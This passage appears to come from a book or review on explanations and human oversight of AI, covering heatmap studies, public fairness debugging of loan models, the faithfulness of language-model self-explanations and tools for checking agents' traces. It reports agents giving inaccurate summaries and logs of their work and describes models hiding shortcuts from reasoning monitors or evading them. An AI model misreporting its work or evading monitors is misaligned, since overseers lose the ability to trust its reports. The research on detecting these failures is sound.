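Researchers can also plant the fault in the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI system had sorted into two classes. A graph belonged to class A if a certain short stretch of the line contained a peak, and to class B if it contained a valley. The rest of the line had similar peaks and valleys, so people needed a heatmap to find the right stretch. For three of the four groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered only part of that stretch.

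Participants made 20 practice predictions, each followed by the system's actual answer, and then 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy in predicting the system |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody scored above 75% at predicting the system, and guessing would give 50%. A heatmap can therefore be mostly correct and still be little help in predicting a system. The comparison between heatmaps that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive.

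Baer and colleagues did not ask people directly whether they had noticed the mismatch, but did ask them to rate the explanations, including how well they felt they understood the system. These ratings were related to people's accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so a high rating for a shifted heatmap did not indicate that it had helped.

Accurate heatmaps did not guarantee understanding either. Of the 51 people who had them, only 14 could say that the system looked for peaks and valleys in the highlighted stretch, and 31 named a wrong pattern. Some of these 31 had predicted the system's answers well, so a designer who checked only their predictions would have missed their mistaken belief.

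*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on image classifiers, reports an experiment in which people were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions when they saw explanations with no real information about it than when they saw no explanation.

### When explanations helped

Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* that people can notice bias when an explanation makes it visible. In a series of surveys, 818 people judged a model that recommended loans. In one test, the model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. One group saw this model, and another saw a version that the researchers had constrained to treat applicants more equally across gender and age. Both groups saw the same kind of chart, which showed how much each feature counted for or against an applicant.

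People who saw the biased model perceived significantly more bias, but the effect was small (*d* = 0.33). If the scores followed a bell curve, a random person from the biased-model group would have a higher score than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time. In another experiment, people showed better understanding and perceived more bias when a chart included explicit figures for each feature's influence than when they had to work out the influence themselves.

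The surveys made the fault fairly easy to find, since they listed sex among only five features and asked about discrimination after each applicant. Some people called even the fairer model discriminatory just because sex and age were listed. Changing the chart's design for the same biased model shifted perceived bias almost as much (*d* = 0.27) as replacing the model did. A high bias score can therefore reflect the chart as well as the model.

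Explanations helped much more in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025). Participants tried to work out what had caused a problem for an agent, a program that had learned to act by trial and error. The causes included someone moving or removing an object it needed. People with explanations identified 65% of the causes, and people without them 27%. But participants already knew there was a problem, and they built their answers from lists of objects and actions. Explanations may be more useful for diagnosing a known problem than for noticing one.

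### Making faults easier to notice

Telling people what to look for can help, as it did with the concept scores, but the warning probably has to be specific. The railway participants had heard about excessive similarity in general but did not apply the lesson to backgrounds. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a more specific warning. Its 48 participants decided parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions were significantly less biased than when they worked alone, but only marginally fairer than with just the recommendations. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the study shows how people respond to a warning, not whether they can detect a fault.

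People need less prior suspicion to notice a fault when they can compare cases. The loan surveys included a man and a woman who were alike in every other feature, but only one of them got a loan. Such a pair points to the role of sex even without an explanation. The bar exam display prevented this kind of comparison because it showed similar candidates' real exam results but not the model's predictions for them. If it had shown these, people could have seen that the model predicted failure for Black men whatever their grades.

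An engineer could also compare two models. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, three of the four heatmap methods gave rather different results for the faulty and sound models, even on images without a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations can reveal unknown faults through such differences. But the engineer with the knee X-rays has only the faulty model, so she doesn't know what a normal heatmap looks like. Even if she trained a second model, the heatmaps might differ for harmless reasons.

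In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people difficult science and mathematics problems with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Their figures imply that people caught about 47% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 42% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 53% when they saw arguments for and against it. With 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance, and even the highest rate was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

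The engineer can test the model directly by changing an input and watching the output. For example, the engineer could take 100 untagged X-rays that the model classifies as healthy and add the tag to each. If the model then predicts arthritis for 90 of them, it depends on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues used this fraction, which they call the spurious score, to check that the faults they planted had worked. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as sound if it scored below 0.1. The test can also correct false alarms, since their heatmaps sometimes highlighted a tag that the model did not use.

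The same approach would reveal the fault in the bar exam model. If a user improved a Black man's grades, the model would still predict "fail", but if the user changed his gender, it would predict "pass". A user who changed only grades would learn that they don't affect the prediction, but wouldn't learn what does.

A program can instead search for a change that alters the prediction, so the user doesn't need to suspect a particular fault first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes methods that alter an image just enough to change the prediction, for example from "not smiling" to "smiling". If the altered image has a different background but the same mouth, the classifier has probably learned a shortcut. The user still has to recognise that the background should not matter. The change also has to be realistic, because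 networks behave unpredictably on images unlike any they have learned from. It must be easy to see and ideally involve only one thing.

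## A loan model: letting the public correct unfair decisions

A program that decides on loans is harder to correct than a wolf detector that relies on snow, because people disagree about what should count for or against an applicant. Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, asked members of the public to look for unfair decisions by a loan program and adjust the reasons behind them. They called this explanatory fairness debugging, where a "bug" is a decision that conflicts with the user's idea of fairness.

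The researchers began with online workshops for 12 people who had applied for loans before: three in the United States, five in the United Kingdom and four in Japan. The groups discussed invented applications. In one, a homeowner with a very good credit score got a small loan for a used car, while in another, an applicant with very similar details was refused. Participants wanted to compare such pairs side by side and to know how close each decision had been, which attributes the program used and how much each one counted. They often feared it used information they could not see. Some thought borderline cases needed human judgement, so the prototype let users flag an application for a person to review.

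### One application on the screen

The program used logistic regression, a method that gives each attribute a weight. It multiplies each weight by the applicant's value for that attribute, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total score into a probability of acceptance:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Nakao and colleagues trained the loan model on 700 past decisions from a financial company, using 26 attributes. A score of zero gives 50%, and the model accepts anyone above that.

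In an invented example, a foreign applicant's income adds 0.5 to her score and her years with the bank add 0.2, but her credit risk subtracts 0.4 and her nationality subtracts 0.6. Her total score of −0.3 gives her a 43% probability of acceptance, so the program rejects her.

A user might find her application by sorting the list by confidence and looking near the 50% line. Clicking on it opens a chart with a bar for each attribute. The length and direction of a bar show the attribute's weight. Its colour shows how the attribute affected this applicant, with blue for a positive effect, red for a negative one and stronger colour for a larger one. A second chart plots all the other applications by their similarity to hers and their probability of acceptance. There the user finds a citizen with the same income, history and credit risk. He has no deduction for nationality, so his score is 0.3,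 and the program accepted him at 57%.

The user marks the rejection as unfair, clicks "suggest changes" and drags the nationality bar to zero. With that weight, the woman would also score 0.3 and get her loan. But the prototype did not recalculate its decisions, so users could not see whether a change had helped. The researchers worked out the effects of corrections after the study.

### What people considered unfair

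In the main study, 388 people recruited online spent 20 minutes with 300 applications. Most (345) came from Europe, and more than half had some experience of programming, AI or statistics. On average they marked 28 decisions as fair and 7 as unfair.

When asked how they had judged fairness, 26% of participants mentioned affordability (whether the applicant could repay). Another 16% mentioned equality of opportunity, and 15% mentioned individual fairness, the idea that similar applicants should get similar decisions. Many looked closely at the purpose of the loan, which fairness research seldom treats as a sensitive attribute.

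The researchers also compared participants by their countries' scores on Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. People from countries with a low tolerance for uncertainty marked 7.4 decisions as unfair on average, compared with 4.5 for the rest. These scores describe countries rather than individuals, and this was one of many comparisons, so the difference is only weak evidence that culture matters.

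The program was known to favor citizens over foreigners. The researchers measured this by its disparate impact, which is the acceptance rate for foreigners divided by the rate for citizens. If a bank accepts 80% of citizens and 60% of foreigners, the ratio is 0.75. Under a common legal benchmark in the United States, anything below 0.8 counts as discrimination. The program's ratio was 0.718, while the ratio in the company's own data was 0.854, so the program's decisions were less equal than the ones it had learned from.

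Of the 388 participants, 230 changed at least one weight. When the researchers averaged everyone's suggestions for each application and recalculated the decisions, the ratio rose to 0.814, just above the benchmark. They then applied each person's suggestions separately. The suggestions from exactly half of the 230 raised the ratio, to an average of 0.91, and those from the other half lowered it, to an average of 0.63.

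It is also doubtful how far participants were deliberately correcting the bias against foreigners. Those who raised the ratio and those who lowered it did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ over attributes such as credit risk and loan type. Participants called decisions about foreigners unfair more often than decisions about citizens, and Nakao and colleagues took this as a sign that participants had noticed the bias. But 58% of the "unfair" marks concerned loans that the program had granted to citizens. Some participants may have marked these loans because they objected to favouritism, and others because they thought the borrower could not afford the loan.

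The combined figure also covers only the applications people had reviewed, so it does not show how a corrected program would treat new applicants. The researchers did not report how the corrections affected accuracy.

### When the user is no longer the only judge

Alice decides where her own email belongs, and if she is wrong, she has to look for the message. The participants in the loan study, by contrast, were neither the applicants nor the bank. A change to the weight for nationality would affect every foreign applicant, and another participant might sincerely want the opposite change. No single weight for income would satisfy both a person who wants to raise it to protect people from debts they can't repay and a person who wants to lower it so that low earners have a chance.

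Measures of fairness can conflict too. Suppose 100 citizens and 100 foreigners apply, and 80 of the citizens and 50 of the foreigners would repay. A program that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to exactly those 130 people. Everyone who would repay would get a loan, whatever their nationality, but the ratio of acceptance rates would be 50/80, or 0.625. To reach 0.8, the program would have to accept 14 foreigners who would not repay, or turn down 18 citizens who would.

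Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, studied which measures people prefer by having people without AI expertise assess a credit model in sessions of nearly two hours. The 26 people in the main analysis each chose about six attributes that should not lead to discrimination, and together they chose 19 of the 20 available. They chose gender, age and being a foreign worker most often, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

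Their favourite measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision to stay the same if only one attribute changes. Nobody chose demographic parity, which compares groups' acceptance rates, as the nationality ratio does. A program that ignores nationality passes the counterfactual test, but it may still fail demographic parity by rejecting foreigners more often, if they have usually spent fewer years with the bank.

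Twenty of the 26 participants used different fairness measures for different attributes, and ten changed their priorities during the session. For several of the most common choices, they would accept an average deviation of only 3% to 6% from perfect fairness, whereas experts often allow 10% or 20%. Luo and colleagues left out four other participants who cared only about whether the model used the right information to judge ability to repay, so the full range of opinion was wider.

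In *EARN Fairness* (2024), three teams of six people negotiated over fairness measures for a credit model, and they usually compromised by combining several instead of choosing one. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) presents a prototype that also let 18 people build their own measures and apply them to a model immediately. These tools help people say what they mean by fairness, but someone still has to decide whose measure the bank should use.

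### Retraining a model on people's corrections

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues retrained loan models on the public's feedback. If someone marked a decision as unfair, the researchers added the application to the training data with the decision reversed. People could also change the attributes' weights.

In the first study, 58 people gave feedback without seeing its effects. The researchers combined the feedback in three ways, each of which lowered the model's accuracy, from 66.6% to between 65.0% and 66.1%. They measured fairness by dividing the acceptance rate of the least accepted group by that of the most accepted group. This ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender, from 0.46 to 0.47 for age, and from 0.65 to between 0.66 and 0.68 for marital status.

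The second study was more like EluciDebug. The program retrained each user's personal model after each correction, showed its accuracy and two fairness measures, and let users undo their last change. Afterwards, the researchers combined the feedback from all 66 participants into a shared model.

| Shared model | Before | With "unfair" marks | With marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
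| Ratio for gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Ratio for marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Ratio for age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Accuracy fell again, and this time most of the ratios fell too. Taka and colleagues describe the results for gender as still fair because the ratio stayed above 0.8, but it did so only in the version without weight changes. Seeing the effects was not enough to make the shared model fairer. The comparison with the first study does not show that it made people's feedback worse, because the second study used different training data and started from a fairer model.

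Combining users' feedback into one shared model caused some of the problems. The second measure on the screen was the average odds difference, which compares how often a program accepts people from different groups, separately for those who should and should not get a loan. For age, this gap shrank by 5% to 7% on average in people's personal models but grew by 13% to 24% in the shared model. Everyone had seen the applications in the same order, so many people corrected the same few. Users could also only mark decisions as unfair, so someone who thought a decision was fair could not vote against changing it.

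Simulated users avoid these disagreements. *FairCaipi* (Heidrich, Slany and colleagues, 2023) adapted CAIPI to remove gender bias from a credit model. When the model's explanation for a decision relied on the applicant's gender, the program added a copy of the application with the other gender and the same outcome. After 100 rounds, accuracy had risen from 73% to 76%, and the gap between women's and men's chances of a bad credit rating had fallen from 8.9 to 4.5 percentage points.

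The simulated user knew all the correct outcomes and never overlooked a biased explanation. The model also received more labelled applications during the process, which may account for some of the improvement in accuracy. An automatic method that reweights the training data eliminated the gap in ratings and reached 72% accuracy, but it increased the average difference in men's and women's odds. Heidrich and colleagues expect their method to work less well when the bias comes through other attributes related to gender.

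Research on newer tools has not settled whether real users can do as well. *FairLoop* (2025) describes software that lets people edit unfair rules in a decision tree fitted to imitate a neural network, but its developers had not yet tested it with users or added a measure of fairness.

### Should a system honour every correction?

EluciDebug's designers held that a system should always honour its user's feedback. A bank that did this for one of the 230 people who changed weights, picked at random, would have had an even chance of treating foreigners worse. A shared system also can't always honour everyone's feedback, because applying one person's correction can mean overriding someone else's.

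A bank could instead reject any correction that lowers a chosen fairness score. This would protect foreign applicants from some harmful changes, but it would also shut out people with a different view of fairness. For example, someone concerned about affordability might lower the nationality ratio without wishing to disadvantage foreigners. Taka and colleagues considered ignoring participants who consistently gave bad feedback, but pointed out that what counts as bad depends on the measure. A fairness score can also improve without benefiting anyone. In Satriani and colleagues' most heavily corrected gender classifier, errors became more evenly divided between men and women but increased for both.

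Heidrich and colleagues propose warning users when a correction, or a failure to make one, worsens a fairness measure. Users would see the conflict and still make the choice themselves, but the researchers have not tested the warnings with people. Users would also need to understand the measure. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers explored a job-matching program through a dashboard of fairness measures. Most identified the most disadvantaged group, but the median score on a test of how the dashboard and its measures worked was only 43%, up from 40% before they used it. How well participants thought they understood depended more on prior familiarity than on what they actually knew.

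Nakao and colleagues accept that users can also be biased and that a system could reproduce their biases. They reply that a small group of technical experts currently controls these systems and the people affected have no say. They would treat public feedback as one contribution among several, and they call for safeguards against harmful corrections.

This is a good argument for consulting the public, but it does not show that the feedback is free of prejudice. Taka and colleagues found no sign in their first study that a participant's age, gender or ethnicity affected how fair the resulting model was, though with 58 people they could easily have missed an effect. Averaging many people's corrections reduced the bias against foreigners in the original loan study. Averaging works when people's mistakes cancel out, so it would not remove a prejudice that most of them share.

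## AI agents: checking what an agent did against what it says

The loan program's explanations came from its weights, the Whyline's from a recorded run, and LIME's from the model's predictions. A language model can explain itself fluently, but it generates the explanation as it does all its other text, one likely word after another. Nothing in that process ensures that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer, so users can't assume that it does, even though it may.

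Checking a system against its explanations matters more now that language models work as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent usually ends with a summary of what it did, and the software around it keeps a trace, which is a record of its steps in order. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents a tool for checking web agents, gives an example of how the two can differ. An agent's summary might say that it found a product that met all the user's requirements, when it had not applied the right filters and had missed a suitable product. The user can find this out only by checking what the agent did.

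### Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

Researchers test a language model's explanation by checking what follows from it, because nobody can read the model's calculation and compare the two directly. If a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason, a much younger patient with the same symptoms should often get a different answer. So researchers show someone the explanation, ask them to predict the model's answer to a changed question, and then ask the model that question. They also collect predictions from someone who hasn't seen the explanation, since many answers are easy to guess without it.

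Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this into a score:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor gets 80 of 100 changed questions right without the explanations and 86 with them. The explanations removed 6 of the 20 errors, so the gain is 30%. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they misled the predictor.

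Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person and asked for a judgement, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. The changed question in each pair usually came from another record in the same data that differed in one or two details. Five language models made the predictions.

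Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37% across models, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain averaged 43% on questions about diabetes but only 6% on moral dilemmas. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the changed question wrong after reading them.

In one of the dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, which again killed the men. The stated principle would have kept the car going straight both times, but someone who had seen only the first answer would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

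A prediction can fail even when the explanation is true, because models often give different answers to the same question and no explanation can predict this variation. For two of the models, Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest gain possible given this variation. It was 78% for one and 91% for the other, but the actual gain was about 35% for both, so the variation explains only part of the shortfall.

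An explanation can also help a predictor without revealing anything about the model, for instance by pointing out which symptoms matter in heart disease. To test for this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer (for example, Claude instead of GPT-5). The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply.

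### More confidence than accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave a similar test to 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

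The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Explanations tended to help when they contained a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. Sometimes they led people away from a correct prediction. One participant noticed that an explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer.

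Language models taking the same kind of test gained far more from the explanations, about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. The comparison is rough because the models could decline to make a prediction. But on the questions that people had also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Mayne and colleagues' results may therefore overstate how much a human reader would learn from the same explanations.

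### Changing the question to test the explanation

A user who can run the model can observe the effect of a change instead of having to predict it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by the language model Gemma 3 in explaining code that contained a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 runs, for example as 2 to 9.

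Gemma may have made the mistake because it relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 runs. It came back with "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range. The method is the same as adding a hospital tag to an X-ray to see whether the diagnosis changes.

Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation. One AI model reads another's responses, picks out something unexpected and tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause. Each case costs one or two dollars. In one case, a model invented a file name when it called a tool. The cause was an instruction to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

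The researchers trust the measured effect of each edit, but not the explanation the investigating model writes from the edits, which may be partly wrong or miss a cause. They also tried to predict the effects of edits from a model's internal activity, using three tools that translate that activity into words or labelled features. None made the predictions more accurate. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other.

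Models trained on the results of such experiments became much better at predicting how an edit would change their own answers. However, a second model trained on the same results predicted those changes just as well, so Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations, but they used different models and a different test. When models were trained to write better explanations, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were false.

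### Penalising the explanation instead of the behaviour

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would then overestimate the improvement. Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar gap in image classifiers, where training the explanation changed the explanation more than it changed the network's behaviour.

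Mayne and colleagues' questions gave the models no clear incentive to misreport their reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that has one. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report on that model, the blogger thezvi writes that the model's reasoning is readable by default. But when the model has a motive to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, it often can, although it then performs worse on hard tasks.

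### AGDebugger: returning to an earlier message

Changing a prompt and rerunning the model works well for a single answer, but an agent may take dozens of steps, and a change at the beginning can make all the later ones different. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, interviewed five developers who built teams of agents. The developers saved all the agents' messages, often 50 to 100 or more per task, to a single text file and read it afterwards. To test a fix, they had to restart the task and wait to see whether the error recurred.

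The researchers built AGDebugger to let developers restart from the middle. They tried it on a team of five agents. The Orchestrator makes a plan and gives the others instructions, the Web Surfer operates a browser, the File Surfer reads files, the Coder writes programs, and the Executor runs them. They work together by sending one another text messages. A user debugs the team as follows:

1. Browse the messages, which AGDebugger lists in order with their senders. An overview shows each message as a small coloured block, and clicking on a block opens the full text.
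2. Choose an earlier message and return to it. AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before each message, including the web page that the Web Surfer has open.
3. Edit the message, or leave it alone to see what happens on a second try.
4. Run the agents again from that point.
5. Compare the new run with the old one. The overview shows them in neighbouring columns and marks where they split.

An edited message replaces the original, and the agents respond to it as they would to any message from another agent. Users therefore correct the system in the same place they read about it, as with the bars in EluciDebug. The messages are also better evidence than a summary written afterwards, because they include the instructions that the Web Surfer receives from the Orchestrator and acts on. The log also contains the agents' "thoughts", but the agents do not send these to one another, so users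 have less reason to assume that the thoughts caused what happened next.

### A wrong answer about the Yankees

In one of the failed tasks, a team of agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. Walks and at bats are two columns in a table of players' statistics, so the team had to find the table, pick out the player with the most walks and read the other column. The correct answer is 519. The agents exchanged 71 messages, totaling more than 6,000 words, and gave a wrong answer.

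People who read the log found several faults. The Web Surfer had reached the right page but misread the table. The Orchestrator's instructions were too general and left out useful steps such as sorting the table. The agents also tended to fall back on the statistics of a famous player from the 1977 team.

The Orchestrator had asked the Web Surfer to identify the player with the most walks and report his at bats. One participant in the user study rewrote this message to tell the Web Surfer to sort the table by walks and report the at bats in the first row. Another deleted the second half, so that the Web Surfer only had to identify the player. A third went back to the original question and added that a Python library might be able to look up old baseball statistics. Each edit tested a different idea about what had gone wrong: the instruction was too vague, it asked for too much at once, or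 searching the web was the wrong plan.

### Two correct answers in eight sessions

In the first part of Epperson and colleagues' two-part user study, six people looked for the errors in two failed runs, with 15 minutes for each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the overview, for the other. They described the errors equally well with both, although five of the six preferred the full version. On average, they spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading the log before they tried an edit.

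In the second part, eight other people each received one failed run and a list of its known errors, and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer. Of their 24 edits, 14 made an instruction more specific, 5 simplified one and 5 changed the plan. Only two people got the correct answer, and both had edited an early message. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table first.

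Participants rated the ability to go back and edit messages 4.9 out of 5 on average, and said it helped them understand what the agents were doing. The study offers little evidence beyond their opinions. Nobody in the second part worked without resets, so that part can't show whether resets made a repair more likely. The first part found no difference in how well people described the errors.

The participants were also in a better position than most users. All of them had experience with language models, and they knew that the run had failed and what the correct answer was. Someone who asks an agent for a baseball statistic they don't know first has to notice that the answer is wrong.

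### What people miss when they check an agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how well people notice such errors. They used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each gave it three tasks to work on at the same time.

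One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and one of them noticed because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

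Another task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also asked for two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items, and believed it. The cart in the browser contained only two items. Because the log was wrong, a summary that matched it would have been wrong too. The participant could have found the mistake only by looking at the cart.

In the second study, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to screenshots, and the third was a checklist of the task's requirements, along with the agent's assumptions.

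| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People saw each kind of summary on different tasks, so the comparison is only approximate. But their reasons for accepting wrong answers suggest why the flowchart did badly. They often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done the same. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly, and a flowchart shows the plan more clearly than the execution.

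The researchers then combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half with this interface and half with one like the original. They were right 77% of the time with the new interface and 73% with the old one, and took just under four minutes per answer with both.

The published averages imply that this small difference came entirely from people rejecting two fewer right answers with the new interface, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface did make them faster when they caught an error, at 230 seconds instead of 271. It also made them more confident in their judgement when they missed one, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 for the old interface.

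The checklist, which the researchers had prepared by hand from the agent's trace, may have caused some of this false confidence. If the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. The new interface made the agent's account easier to read but no more accurate. Participants could check individual facts, but one pointed out that there was no way to tell whether the agent's search was complete.

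Other new tools make traces easier to follow. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who saw a finished run as a diagram of connected steps recalled 94% of the major steps, compared with 78% for people who saw it as a chat. But people who know the steps can still miss an error. In one of the study's tasks, an agent read the existing reviews in a spreadsheet but did not use them to filter out old reviews before it updated the sheet. Someone who remembered that the agent had read the reviews could easily assume it had used them. The diagram also lets people check more directly by rerunning a single step and comparing the result with the agent's final output.

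*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of coding agents' traces, using ten traces from real sessions and one multiple-choice question about each. People understood the runs and located errors better and faster with the display than with the agent's ordinary log. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people could find information in agents' runs. Both tests directed people to something specific in the trace, but in everyday use nobody tells them where to look or that there is anything to find.

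Most users probably check less carefully than the participants in these studies. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot checks and quick judgements, not full reviews. It also cites a study of four software engineers, who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

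### Reruns that differ by chance

A user who finds a suspicious step can edit it and run the agent again, but a single successful rerun is weak evidence that the edit helped. If a failed run would succeed 30% of the time when restarted unchanged from the same point, an edit that has no effect will also appear to work 30% of the time. If the user reruns the edited version five times, a useless edit has only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least four times. It is safer still to rerun the original message as often as the edited one, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their 30 runs of each prompt. These reruns can be slow and expensive with an agent that takes 71 messages to answer a question.

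A failed rerun is hard to interpret too. Because agents keep their earlier messages, a change late in the conversation may have little influence. After several attempts, one AGDebugger user resorted to capital letters, writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". Others gave the Web Surfer sensible instructions that it could not carry out. It handles one action at a time, so an instruction to visit three websites before replying failed even if those websites had the answer. A user who misunderstands how the agent works may therefore drop a correct idea about the fault.

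Returning to an earlier point does not restore everything. AGDebugger saves the address of a web page and the position on it, but not the state of the website behind it. A reset also cannot unsend an email the agent has sent. Epperson and colleagues suggest that developers add safeguards for actions like these, such as a check before the agent carries them out.

Even a successful edit fixes only one run. The participant who told the Web Surfer to sort the table changed the Orchestrator's vague message without changing the Orchestrator itself. If the next question were about the Boston Red Sox, the Orchestrator might give the same vague instruction. In EluciDebug, by contrast, dragging a word's bar changed how the classifier would treat every later message containing that word.

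To make the repair last, the user would have to turn it into a general rule, such as always sorting a table before looking for its highest value, and add it to the Orchestrator's standing instructions. They would then need to test the rule on other tasks, since one that helps with baseball statistics could cause errors elsewhere. AGDebugger lets users edit those instructions, but none of the eight participants did. From their comments, they seemed worried about breaking an agent they did not understand well enough.
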